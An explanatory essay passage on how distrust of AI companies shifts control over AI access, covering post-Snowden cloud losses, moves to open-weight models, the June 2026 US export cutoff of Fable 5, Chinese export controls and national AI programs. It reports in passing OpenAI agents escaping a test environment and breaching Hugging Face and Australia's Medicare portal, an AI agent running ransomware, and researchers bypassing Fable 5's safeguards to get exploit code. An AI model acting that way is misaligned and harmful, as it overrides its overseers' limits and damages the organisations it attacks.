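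By June 2015, Forrester had surveyed customers for the first time, and the results implied that US vendors would lose $47 billion over three years (Ferrara, 2015, *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates*). Most of the loss fell on traditional outsourcing firms, while cloud services accounted for just over $500 million, about 2 percent of Castro's low estimate. More companies reported taking control of their own security and encryption than leaving American providers. In June 2015, ITIF said that losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion but gave no new total (Fortune, 2015). Forrester's figure is more credible because it comes from customers' own accounts of their spending.

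The disclosures did hurt some companies. According to Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms*, Germany said it would end a government contract with Verizon, and the web host ServInt reportedly lost more than half its overseas clients. The network equipment maker Cisco expected to lose about 10 percent of its revenue in one quarter. But Chinese internet companies had been removing Cisco's routers before the disclosures (AIwire, 2015), so the disclosures don't explain all of Cisco's trouble in China.

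The largest cloud companies kept growing. Microsoft's commercial cloud revenue rose 147 percent in the year to mid-2014, according to Capacity Media's *Telecoms in the post-Snowden era*. It might have grown faster without the scandal, so this alone doesn't refute Castro. Later data from Europe is stronger evidence against a lasting loss of customers. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) shows that European companies' share of their own market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has barely changed since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70 percent of the European market.

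European customers may be changing their minds now, for reasons more recent than the Snowden disclosures. Gartner's *Worldwide Sovereign Cloud IaaS Spending Will Total $80 Billion in 2026* (2026) forecasts that a desire for local control will move 20 percent of current work from global to local cloud companies.

### Who gained control

End-to-end encryption moved some control from governments and companies to users. A government could no longer read a WhatsApp conversation by tapping a cable or requesting it from WhatsApp. It had to break into a phone, find an unprotected backup or persuade someone in the conversation to share it. Those methods work against chosen targets but are much harder to use on everyone at once.

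The platforms gave up the ability to read some messages but kept their users, so control stayed concentrated in the companies that run the services. Control was even more concentrated when measured by which governments can compel European customers' cloud providers, because companies with at least 70 percent of the European cloud market are subject to US law. The square of 0.7 is 0.49, so the effective number of controllers by this measure is at most 1 / 0.49, or about two.

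Localization laws dispersed control over data globally by increasing the number of governments with firm control over it. But when a Russian's emails moved from California to Moscow, Russia's security service could get them more easily, and the NSA may still have been able to read them.

### What could recur after an AI incident

The closest AI equivalent to the Snowden disclosures would be a leak showing that an intelligence agency had been secretly reading people's conversations with chatbots. Foreign customers would again have reason to distrust American companies that had broken no law, and the companies would again try to keep those customers with technical guarantees and local servers. Foreign governments could use the leak to justify localization plans they already had, or national AI programs.

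The labs might lose more customers than the cloud companies did. Moving a company's databases and software to another cloud can take years, while a business that uses a model only to summarize documents can send them to a different model almost immediately. Customers whose products depend on one model's behavior would find it harder to switch.

Encryption would protect AI users less than it protects people who send messages. WhatsApp can deliver a message without reading it, but a model has to process a readable question to answer it. In 2013 Forrester advised customers to hold their own encryption keys, which works well for stored files. But a customer who wants a model on someone else's server to analyze those files has to let that server decrypt them. Special chips can partly solve this by hiding the data from the server's owner during processing. Apple announced a system with a similar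 aim, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. Users of such systems still have to trust the people who design the chips and software. Running the model on one's own hardware is safer, but it costs far more than encrypting a website with a free certificate.

Most AI incidents would not resemble the Snowden affair. Encrypting users' questions would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment in July 2026. If criminals used a hosted model to attack a hospital, the public would probably want AI companies to read more of what users type so they could catch the next attack earlier, and encryption would make that harder.

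Governments could turn to data localization again after almost any kind of incident, because they need only a reason to distrust foreign companies. Requiring local processing would cost more for AI than for email, since the country would need advanced chips as well as storage, and the developer would still control the model. A law that only required companies to store chatbot conversations within the country would be much cheaper, and it would give the government a record of questions that many people would never put in an email.

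## How users move to open-weight models when they lose trust in AI companies

Customers who lose trust in an AI company can download an open-weight model and stop using the company's servers. Each customer who does this slightly reduces a frontier lab's control over access to AI. This goes further than the response to the Snowden disclosures, when customers who distrusted American cloud companies mostly stayed with them and took charge of their own encryption.

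The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a company or institution gets worse, people can leave for a substitute (*exit*) or press it to improve (*voice*). Complaints carry more weight when the customer could credibly leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where dissatisfied shippers switched from the state railway to trucks. The railway kept its public funding and lost the customers most likely to demand better service, so it had little reason to improve.

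In July 2026, Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and complained to the companies whose closed models had refused its requests.

### What it takes to leave

A user who wants to leave a closed model needs a good enough substitute, hardware to run it on, people who can operate it, and a license that allows the intended use.

Open-weight substitutes are fairly close behind the best closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares them on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen tests. On September 1, closed models held the top four places, and the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but it took the index scores from others. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated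 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Closed labs have released stronger models since September 1, and each such release widens the gap until the next open release narrows it.

The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led a ranking for building websites when it came out in July. But in a test of professional office work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time.

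Hardware is a bigger obstacle. The memory that a model's weights take up is:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers can compress weights to 4 bits per parameter, with some loss of quality.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical laptop-sized model | 120 billion | 60 GB | A new high-end laptop with 128 GB |
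| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | A company server |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | A very large server, or several smaller ones |

The size of GLM-5.2 comes from Forkast, and the other sizes come from the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. Running a model takes some memory beyond these sizes. Mozilla calculates that the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. Someone who switches to a model on their laptop therefore faces a much larger drop in quality than the three-point gap.

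Mozilla also surveyed about 1,400 developers on what makes open models hard to use. Twenty-seven percent named infrastructure costs, 24 percent maintenance and 23 percent difficult deployment, but only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The survey is more believable because Mozilla had no reason to exaggerate these problems.

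GLM-5.2's license was no obstacle for Hugging Face. The model comes with the MIT License, which allows unrestricted commercial use without registration, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Some other open-weight models have licenses with more conditions.

Users without hardware or technical staff can reduce their dependence on AI companies by renting an open-weight model from a cloud company. They still depend on a host, but if it raises its price or refuses their requests, they can switch to another host that offers the same model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes how competition among hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing.

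### Renting and owning

American models can cost up to 30 times more per token (a word or a fragment of one) than Chinese open-weight models, according to a November report by two House committees, summarized in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). The difference is smaller among the best models. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model costs 60 percent as much as the leading closed model.

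The House report doesn't evaluate the cost of running a model on one's own machines. Suppose a company pays $20,000 a month for a server that can do this (an invented figure). The server pays for itself when the company uses more than this many million tokens a month:

break-even volume = monthly cost of the server / price per million tokens elsewhere

Straight Arrow News gives prices of about $4 per million tokens for American models and as little as 18 cents for comparable Chinese ones. The server breaks even with the $4 model at 5 billion tokens a month, and with a rented model at 18 cents at about 111 billion. A company that only wants to save money will therefore usually rent an open-weight model. One that buys its own hardware probably also wants something else, such as privacy or protection against being cut off.

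### The argument after the breach

Fortune (2026) reports that the closed models that refused Hugging Face's requests were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The best-known switch to open-weight models in 2026 was therefore away from Anthropic's models, during an attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face did not yet know whose models were attacking it, so it can't have switched out of anger at OpenAI. Switching also gave it some privacy, because the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed on its own machines.

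David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on July 19 that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open source competition," according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He added that it made no sense to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway.

On July 24 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, shared an open letter that 25 companies and organizations had signed. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights increase competition, give customers more control and let more people find a model's flaws. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that others can modify the weights in ways that are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength.

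Three days later, Nvidia and 36 other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to share AI security tools. Nvidia contributed software for monitoring agents, Microsoft contributed a system in which several agents look for bugs, and Hugging Face contributed a safer file format for storing models. Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that joining the alliance requires more of a company than backing the letter. Google and OpenAI supported the letter but did not join the alliance.

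Anthropic supported neither. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good." He rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable open and closed models, tighter controls on chips for China, and action against large-scale *distillation* (training a model on another model's outputs).

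| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Published the letter, leads the alliance | Sells more chips when more organizations run their own models |
| Microsoft | Supports both | Rents out servers for open and closed models, and is considering an open model to make one of its own products cheaper |
| Hugging Face | Supports both | Distributes open-weight models |
| Google, OpenAI | Support the letter only | Sell access to closed models but also publish some open ones |
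| Anthropic | Supports neither | Sells access to closed models and accuses Chinese rivals of copying them |

Amodei's opposition to a ban is fairly credible because a ban would protect Anthropic from cheap competitors. His other proposals, chip controls and action on distillation, fit the company's interests better because they would slow Chinese rivals. Chip controls would also reduce Nvidia's sales. Anthropic has told the Senate that operators linked to Alibaba used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to extract 28.8 million exchanges from its models. Alibaba denies this.

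The July breach of Hugging Face supports Nvidia's view that openness favors defenders, but only for one kind of cyberattack. It doesn't weaken Amodei's worry about biology, because making and distributing a vaccine takes longer than the days a company needs to repair a server.

### Does distrust drive adoption?

OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models, publishes the most widely cited figures on which models people use. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55 percent in January 2026 to 33 percent in June, according to an AFP report in Dawn. The US government's restriction on Fable 5 probably caused little of the decline because it came at the end of that period, and the Hugging Face breach caused none of it because it came in July.

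The shift continued after the breach. Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* reports that by August, Chinese models, most of them open-weight, accounted for close to 60 percent of tokens on OpenRouter, almost three times their share in January. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, the same day Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Users who switched that month might have been reacting to the breach or to a strong new model.

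Closed companies' share of requests can fall without any customer leaving. Suppose they handle 55 of 100 requests, and total requests then triple to 300. If their share falls to 33 percent, they handle 99 requests, 80 percent more than before. Something like this seems to have happened to Google. By Mozilla's figures, Google's weekly requests on OpenRouter roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, but those of the Chinese company DeepSeek grew more than twelvefold and overtook them. Much of the change was probably new work going to cheap models. This counts as exit in Hirschman's sense only where a customer moved existing work.

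OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they are mostly developers and companies that chose a service built for switching between models. The data leave out people who use ChatGPT through its own app and companies that buy directly from a lab, so they probably exaggerate the decline of closed models in the whole market. But the data also leave out everyone who runs an open-weight model privately, and the House report warns that such data could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are.

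Companies that explain their choice of model mostly cite cost. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase says switching helped cut its AI spending almost in half while usage kept rising. Lindy, an AI startup, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and expects to save millions. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the House committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. But Airbnb and Anysphere were under investigation for using Chinese AI, so they had good reason to give ordinary business motives.

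Privacy matters more to users who handle sensitive material. In January a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million stored ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organizations that were suing it. A company that runs its own model doesn't leave such records with a provider, so a court can't order the provider to hand them over.

The loss of Fable 5 in June made reliability a more pressing concern. Oren Michels, who heads the startup Barndoor AI, told AFP that depending on one frontier model makes a product "a whole lot less reliable" and that nobody buys from only one provider any more. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the cutoff and promoted it as available across borders. But a company that fears losing access to a model only needs a second provider, which could be another closed lab.

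Distrust helps explain why Chinese companies publish weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, as saying that the company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API," meaning a service that runs on Z.ai's own servers. Customers can use published weights without trusting the company that made them. DoorDash, for example, checks model files for tampering and treats all model output as untrusted.

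The evidence so far suggests that price drove most of the move to open-weight models in 2026, and that distrust mainly affected which customers chose to run models themselves. A better test would compare the labs' market share week by week. If distrust had a large effect, OpenAI should have lost more share than Anthropic and Google after July 21, when it admitted that its models were responsible for the breach.

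### Why nobody can recall released weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every user in June, but published weights are an ordinary set of files. They work without contacting the developer, and anyone who has them can copy them, change them or upload them under another name. If n people hold copies and each deletes theirs with probability d, independently of the others, then:

P(at least one copy survives) = 1 − dⁿ

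If 1,000 holders of a model's weights are each 99 percent likely to obey an order to delete them (invented figures), the chance that at least one copy survives is about 99.996 percent, and one copy is enough to start again.

Modified versions are even harder to find. Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Users can often remove a model's safeguards, and nobody can monitor what they do with it afterwards.

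Any later attempt to centralize AI therefore has to start with future models. A government could merge every American lab into one project, but people elsewhere could still run GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The project would have exclusive control over a new capability only until an open-weight model caught up. For cyber capabilities, that would take four to seven months at the lag the UK institute estimated, provided that some developer kept up and kept publishing weights.

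Published weights also lose value as newer models come out. A hospital that defends itself with a two-year-old model has little protection against attackers with a new one. Publishing a model's weights permanently disperses that model's capabilities, but control over the newest models can still become more concentrated.

### How a ban might work

The Trump administration has debated barring American companies from using Chinese models. Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it," but the House report in November called again for less reliance on Chinese AI. The report recommended tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American open-weight models.

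Officials and commentators have discussed several measures:

| Measure | Who would have to comply | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Put Chinese labs on the Entity List, which restricts dealings with foreign organizations | American companies that do business with those labs | Copies that people already have or can download without dealing with the lab |
| Ban commercial use | Companies that obey US law | Criminals and users abroad |
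| Make companies label models by country of origin | Companies that sell AI products | Models that someone has altered and renamed |
| Require tests before release | Developers within reach of US law | Developers elsewhere, unless their governments agree |

The government could also order hosts such as Hugging Face to remove certain models, but people could still get them from foreign sites.

Cheung and Wang argue that the US government currently has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licenses to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was to take effect. The administration may still find a way to control published weights, since in June it applied export controls to a model for the first time, without a new law. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls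 Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

A ban would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 in some of the training of Inkling, the strongest Western open-weight model as of July. A ban that covered models made this way would apply to American products, but if it exempted them, companies could easily avoid it by slightly retraining a Chinese model.

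If a ban did work, it would consolidate access within the United States. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalizing open weights would favor closed systems and leave leadership in open models to other countries. The Manhattan Institute instead proposes giving AI labs the antitrust exemption they want for cooperating on security, in return for publishing capable models on a regular schedule after independent testing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which each model's degree of openness would depend on its risks.

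### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

American restrictions matter less if Chinese companies keep releasing strong models, and Chinese restrictions matter less if American companies do. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can run these models, but new ones come mostly from a few companies that answer to the Chinese government. Switching to them from American labs therefore disperses control over access but makes users depend on Beijing's decisions about future releases.

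Those decisions have mostly favored openness. China has far less computing power than the United States, and publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models for free. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models. In a speech on July 17, President Xi Jinping called on countries to seize a "historic opportunity" in open-source AI. Days later, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of its new flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, after keeping its top models closed since late 2025.

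ByteDance keeps its main models closed, and at Alibaba, managers who wanted revenue from paid access clashed with engineers who wanted to publish everything.

Beijing was already worried about security before the Hugging Face breach. In early July, the Commerce Ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the discussions to concern over the models' cyber capabilities. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

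On October 16 the government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a license to export the weights or core code of a model that meets any of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

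No released Chinese model is thought to have met the first test, since the largest used about a fifth of that amount. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max meet the second. The controls may cover fewer models than the tests alone would, because The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that they would apply only to models trained on "important data," a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or public safety.

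The draft exempts weights that are already public, which gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final. A ministry spokesperson also promised automatic licenses for open-source work, which would let companies export once they registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models over the internet without a license, but Shivam's (2026) *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* notes that this doesn't help developers who need the weights themselves.

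CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but isn't doing so now. The draft fits both readings, because automatic licenses would let releases continue but would also create an office that knows about each release and could later refuse one. China's reasons for openness still apply to most models, so the supply will probably not stop. Beijing is more likely to hold back the few models it considers most dangerous, which would leave users with substitutes further behind the frontier.

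### If an open-weight model causes the incident

OpenAI's own monitoring revealed its part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Nobody monitors downloaded weights in this way, so if an open-weight model had carried out the attack, investigators might never have identified the model.

If they did identify it, the public would have no provider to press for changes, because the developer couldn't switch the model off. If the developer was Chinese, a president or Congress could take up the existing proposals for a ban. The companies behind Nvidia's letter would oppose a ban but would find it harder to argue that openness makes people safer.

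An attack on a hospital would be the easiest case to imagine. In July the security company Sysdig described what it called the first ransomware operation that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish. A biological attack would be far more frightening, but people disagree about how much a model would contribute. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that attackers mainly lack laboratory experience, materials and equipment, and that closed models could supply much of the same text. This argument weakens the case for restricting only open models, but it is less reassuring if future models can also teach laboratory skills.

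If only one country restricted open-weight models, foreign models would still be available. Restrictions in both the United States and China would affect most of the supply, and the two governments share some fears. China's draft export controls would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP that if models as strong as Anthropic's Mythos are considered risky, "China will also not want them to be open."

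Chinese scholars have already proposed ways to divide models by risk. Under one plan, developers would only have to file basic models with the government, while frontier models would have to pass a security assessment and the most sensitive models would stay closed. CNAS warns that governments lack reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, so they could approve a model that turns out to be dangerous and then be unable to recall it.

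New rules would bind banks, hospitals and other organizations that obey the law, and many of them would go back to closed models. This would concentrate control over legitimate users' access, but the attackers who had caused the harm would keep the weights they already had.

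## How other countries respond by building their own AI

A government that distrusts foreign AI companies can download an open-weight model, but it can also pay for its own data centers, chips and models. *Sovereign AI* is AI that a country can run and govern without another country's permission. Many governments wanted it before June 2026, when the United States gave them a new reason by restricting foreigners' access to two of the best American models.

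### The June 2026 cutoff

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a license before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

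The letter left Americans free to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The Indian Express reported in *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* that Anthropic also asked Amazon Web Services, a cloud company that resold the models, to revoke access in every region.

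This was a government restriction, not an AI accident. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Nobody reported an attack or any harm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

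Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so its tests are not neutral evidence. If the results are accurate, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 but did not deny them the capability that had worried officials.

The Commerce Department lifted the restriction in two steps. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Everyone else still needed a license, and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

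By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, computing power for testing them, and prompt reports of serious bypasses. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two weeks were spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The controls ended after 18 days, but the promises still applied. Anthropic was still working with the government on when foreign partners could use Mythos 5 again.

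The legal basis for the controls was questionable. Commerce used an *is-informed letter*, which tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question exports anything, since the user never sees the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the controls were lifted a week later, which left the question open.

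Even if a Commerce Department letter has a weak legal basis, foreign customers have little protection, because the letter takes effect before a court can rule on it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at Commerce, said that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global. Commerce alone could therefore force a company to withdraw a model worldwide over a weekend.

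### How governments and customers reacted

The European Commission said that security measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). It then had to negotiate with the White House instead of with Anthropic. The British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, 2026, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*).

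Politicians who agree on little else called for sovereign AI. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists among them Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, and Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, who lead far-right parties in France and the Netherlands. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country that relies on others for AI can be cut off overnight. He thought France could compete because it had nuclear power, good engineers and companies such as the AI developer Mistral, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*.

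India was Anthropic's second-largest market. Proposals there included a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year and wider use of open-source and Chinese models (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). No government had agreed to pay for such a fund.

Customers complained too, but fewer of them planned to leave. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music startup, told AFP in a story carried by Dawn that he first noticed his dependence on Fable 5 when he lost it, and that it was "almost like a drug". Francesca Musiani, a researcher quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, says most European companies still put performance ahead of sovereignty. The article also cites cloud deals that the French company Thales and Spain's Telefónica signed with Google. But they signed those deals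 in May, before the cutoff, so the deals don't show how companies responded to it.

### What the cutoff can show about an AI incident

A major AI incident could lead to sovereign AI if it alarms officials in Washington, they restrict foreign access to American models, and other governments then build substitutes. The June episode makes such restrictions easier to believe, because Commerce restricted two models over a bypass that had hurt nobody. It also shows that foreign politicians from across the spectrum will demand substitutes within days.

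Foreign governments' reaction to losing Fable 5 in June can't show how they would behave after real harm, because they had no reason to fear the model and saw only a downside to losing it. If the same model had just helped someone shut down hospitals in Lyon, French politicians might have wanted it switched off as much as Washington did. In the closest real case, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and Australia responded mainly with a safety regulator rather than a national model.

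The quarrel between Trump and Anthropic also makes the episode a poor guide. Fortune (2026) suggests that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreign users, since Trump had called the company "out-of-control" and left-wing. So some governments may have avoided Anthropic but kept using other American labs' models. An order covering every American lab would have given them a much stronger reason to build their own.

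Finally, Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few public services can have depended on it. Cutting off a model that hospitals and tax offices had used for two years would do far more damage. A long or general restriction would probably have a larger effect than this episode did, but the episode gives little evidence of how often an incident would lead to such a restriction.

### Four levels of sovereign AI

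"Sovereign AI" can describe anything from a database in Frankfurt to a complete national industry. Each level removes a different dependence.

| Level | Dependence it removes | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Local data storage | The country's courts and regulators no longer need foreign help to reach the data | The model, the company that runs it and the chips are still foreign |
| Local hosting of a foreign model | Data need not leave the country for processing; with open weights, the developer can't switch the model off | A closed model still needs its developer's permission; new versions and chips come from abroad |
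| A domestically trained model | The country can produce new versions without a foreign developer | Training and running the model still take foreign chips |
| Domestic chips and power | Foreign governments can't stop the supply of finished chips or electricity | Chip factories still need foreign machines and materials |

A localization law guarantees only the first level. In June, it would not have kept Fable 5 running for anyone.

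Local hosting is the easiest level to misunderstand, because a country's control depends heavily on whether the model it hosts is open-weight or closed. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from an advisory body to the French government, says that hosting data and computing power in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not stop someone from activating a "kill switch" on American services. A "sovereign cloud" that runs an American closed model therefore does more to protect the data than to keep the service available.

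A country that only runs Chinese open-weight models still depends on China for newer ones. If it also trains a model at home, it gains developers who can keep improving models, including those that began abroad.

No country has fully reached the fourth level. Even Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, depends on machines from the Netherlands and imports nearly all its fuel.

### National programs that began before the cutoff

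The European Union, Switzerland, India and South Korea all had large AI programs before June 2026.

| Program | Began | Public money | Computing power | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: InvestAI | February 2025 | €20 billion fund for "gigafactories," within a €200 billion target that includes private money | About 100,000 advanced chips planned for each gigafactory | A plan for several very large computing centers, on top of 19 smaller "AI factories" |
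| Switzerland: Swiss AI Initiative | December 2023 | About 20 million francs for 2025–2028, not counting the supercomputer | Alps, a supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips | Apertus, a fully open model, in September 2025 |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years | More than 38,000 chips, rented out at subsidized prices | Models of 30 and 105 billion parameters from the startup Sarvam, in February 2026 |
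| South Korea: national foundation model project | Mid-2025 | About 530 billion won ($380 million) | Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and companies | Three of the first five teams passed the first evaluation, in January 2026 |

The cutoff could not have caused any of these. The European Commission had announced new measures on chips and cloud services in early June, days before the Commerce letter. The cutoff could at most speed up or increase spending. India's proposed fund of ₹500 billion a year would be about 24 times the mission's average annual budget. By contrast, Retailleau mostly named existing French assets.

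Europe has planned far more money for computing than for models. OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for European languages, has a budget of €37.4 million, which is less than a fifth of 1 percent of the gigafactory fund. The French AI and Digital Council argues that new French data centers will do little for the country's economy or its control over data if they rent most of their capacity to American technology giants.

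Switzerland shows how much a small program can produce. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained Apertus in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on text in more than 1,000 languages. They published the weights, the training code and the methods for rebuilding the dataset. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a model is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

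Training the larger Apertus model took an estimated 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens), roughly one sixteenth of the 10²⁶ at which California's frontier-AI law begins to apply. At its release, Apertus performed about as well as Llama 3.1, which Meta had published a year earlier. Switzerland can run, inspect and retrain Apertus without anyone's permission, but the model does not compete with Fable 5.

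India and South Korea both found that "domestic" is hard to define. In May 2025, the Indian company Sarvam released a model built on one from France's Mistral, and critics asked what was Indian about it. Sarvam then trained its larger models from scratch on government-subsidized chips. In January 2026, the internet company Naver lost its place in South Korea's national AI project because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, including trained weights. The organizers decided that this did not meet their originality requirement.

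South Korea's strict rule against foreign components makes its national models somewhat less dependent on other countries, but it also makes them more expensive without making them much harder to cut off. Naver, for example, could have kept using the foreign component in its model indefinitely, because nobody can recall published weights.

### Moving a benefits office off an American model

Public services may depend much more on AI in a few years. Denmark's government expects AI to free at least 50 million working hours in the public sector by 2035, according to Dagens' *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock*. Danish digitalization minister Christina Egelund said that Danes had "rather naively bought into platforms that we do not control ourselves."

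Suppose a European benefits office uses a closed American model, through an American cloud company, to summarize 50,000 letters each working day (all figures for the office are invented). After the June cutoff, it decides to switch to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face used in July.

Its staff first have to find every program that uses the American model. This can be difficult. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company may call a restricted model indirectly, for instance through a tool that automatically adopts the newest version. The office then installs GLM-5.2 on two servers in a government data center, so that one can take over if the other fails. It checks the new summaries against a few thousand old letters, runs both models side by side for a month, and then ends its American contract.

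| Who | Could stop the service before the move | Can stop it after the move |
|---|---|---|
| The American developer | Yes, at once | No |
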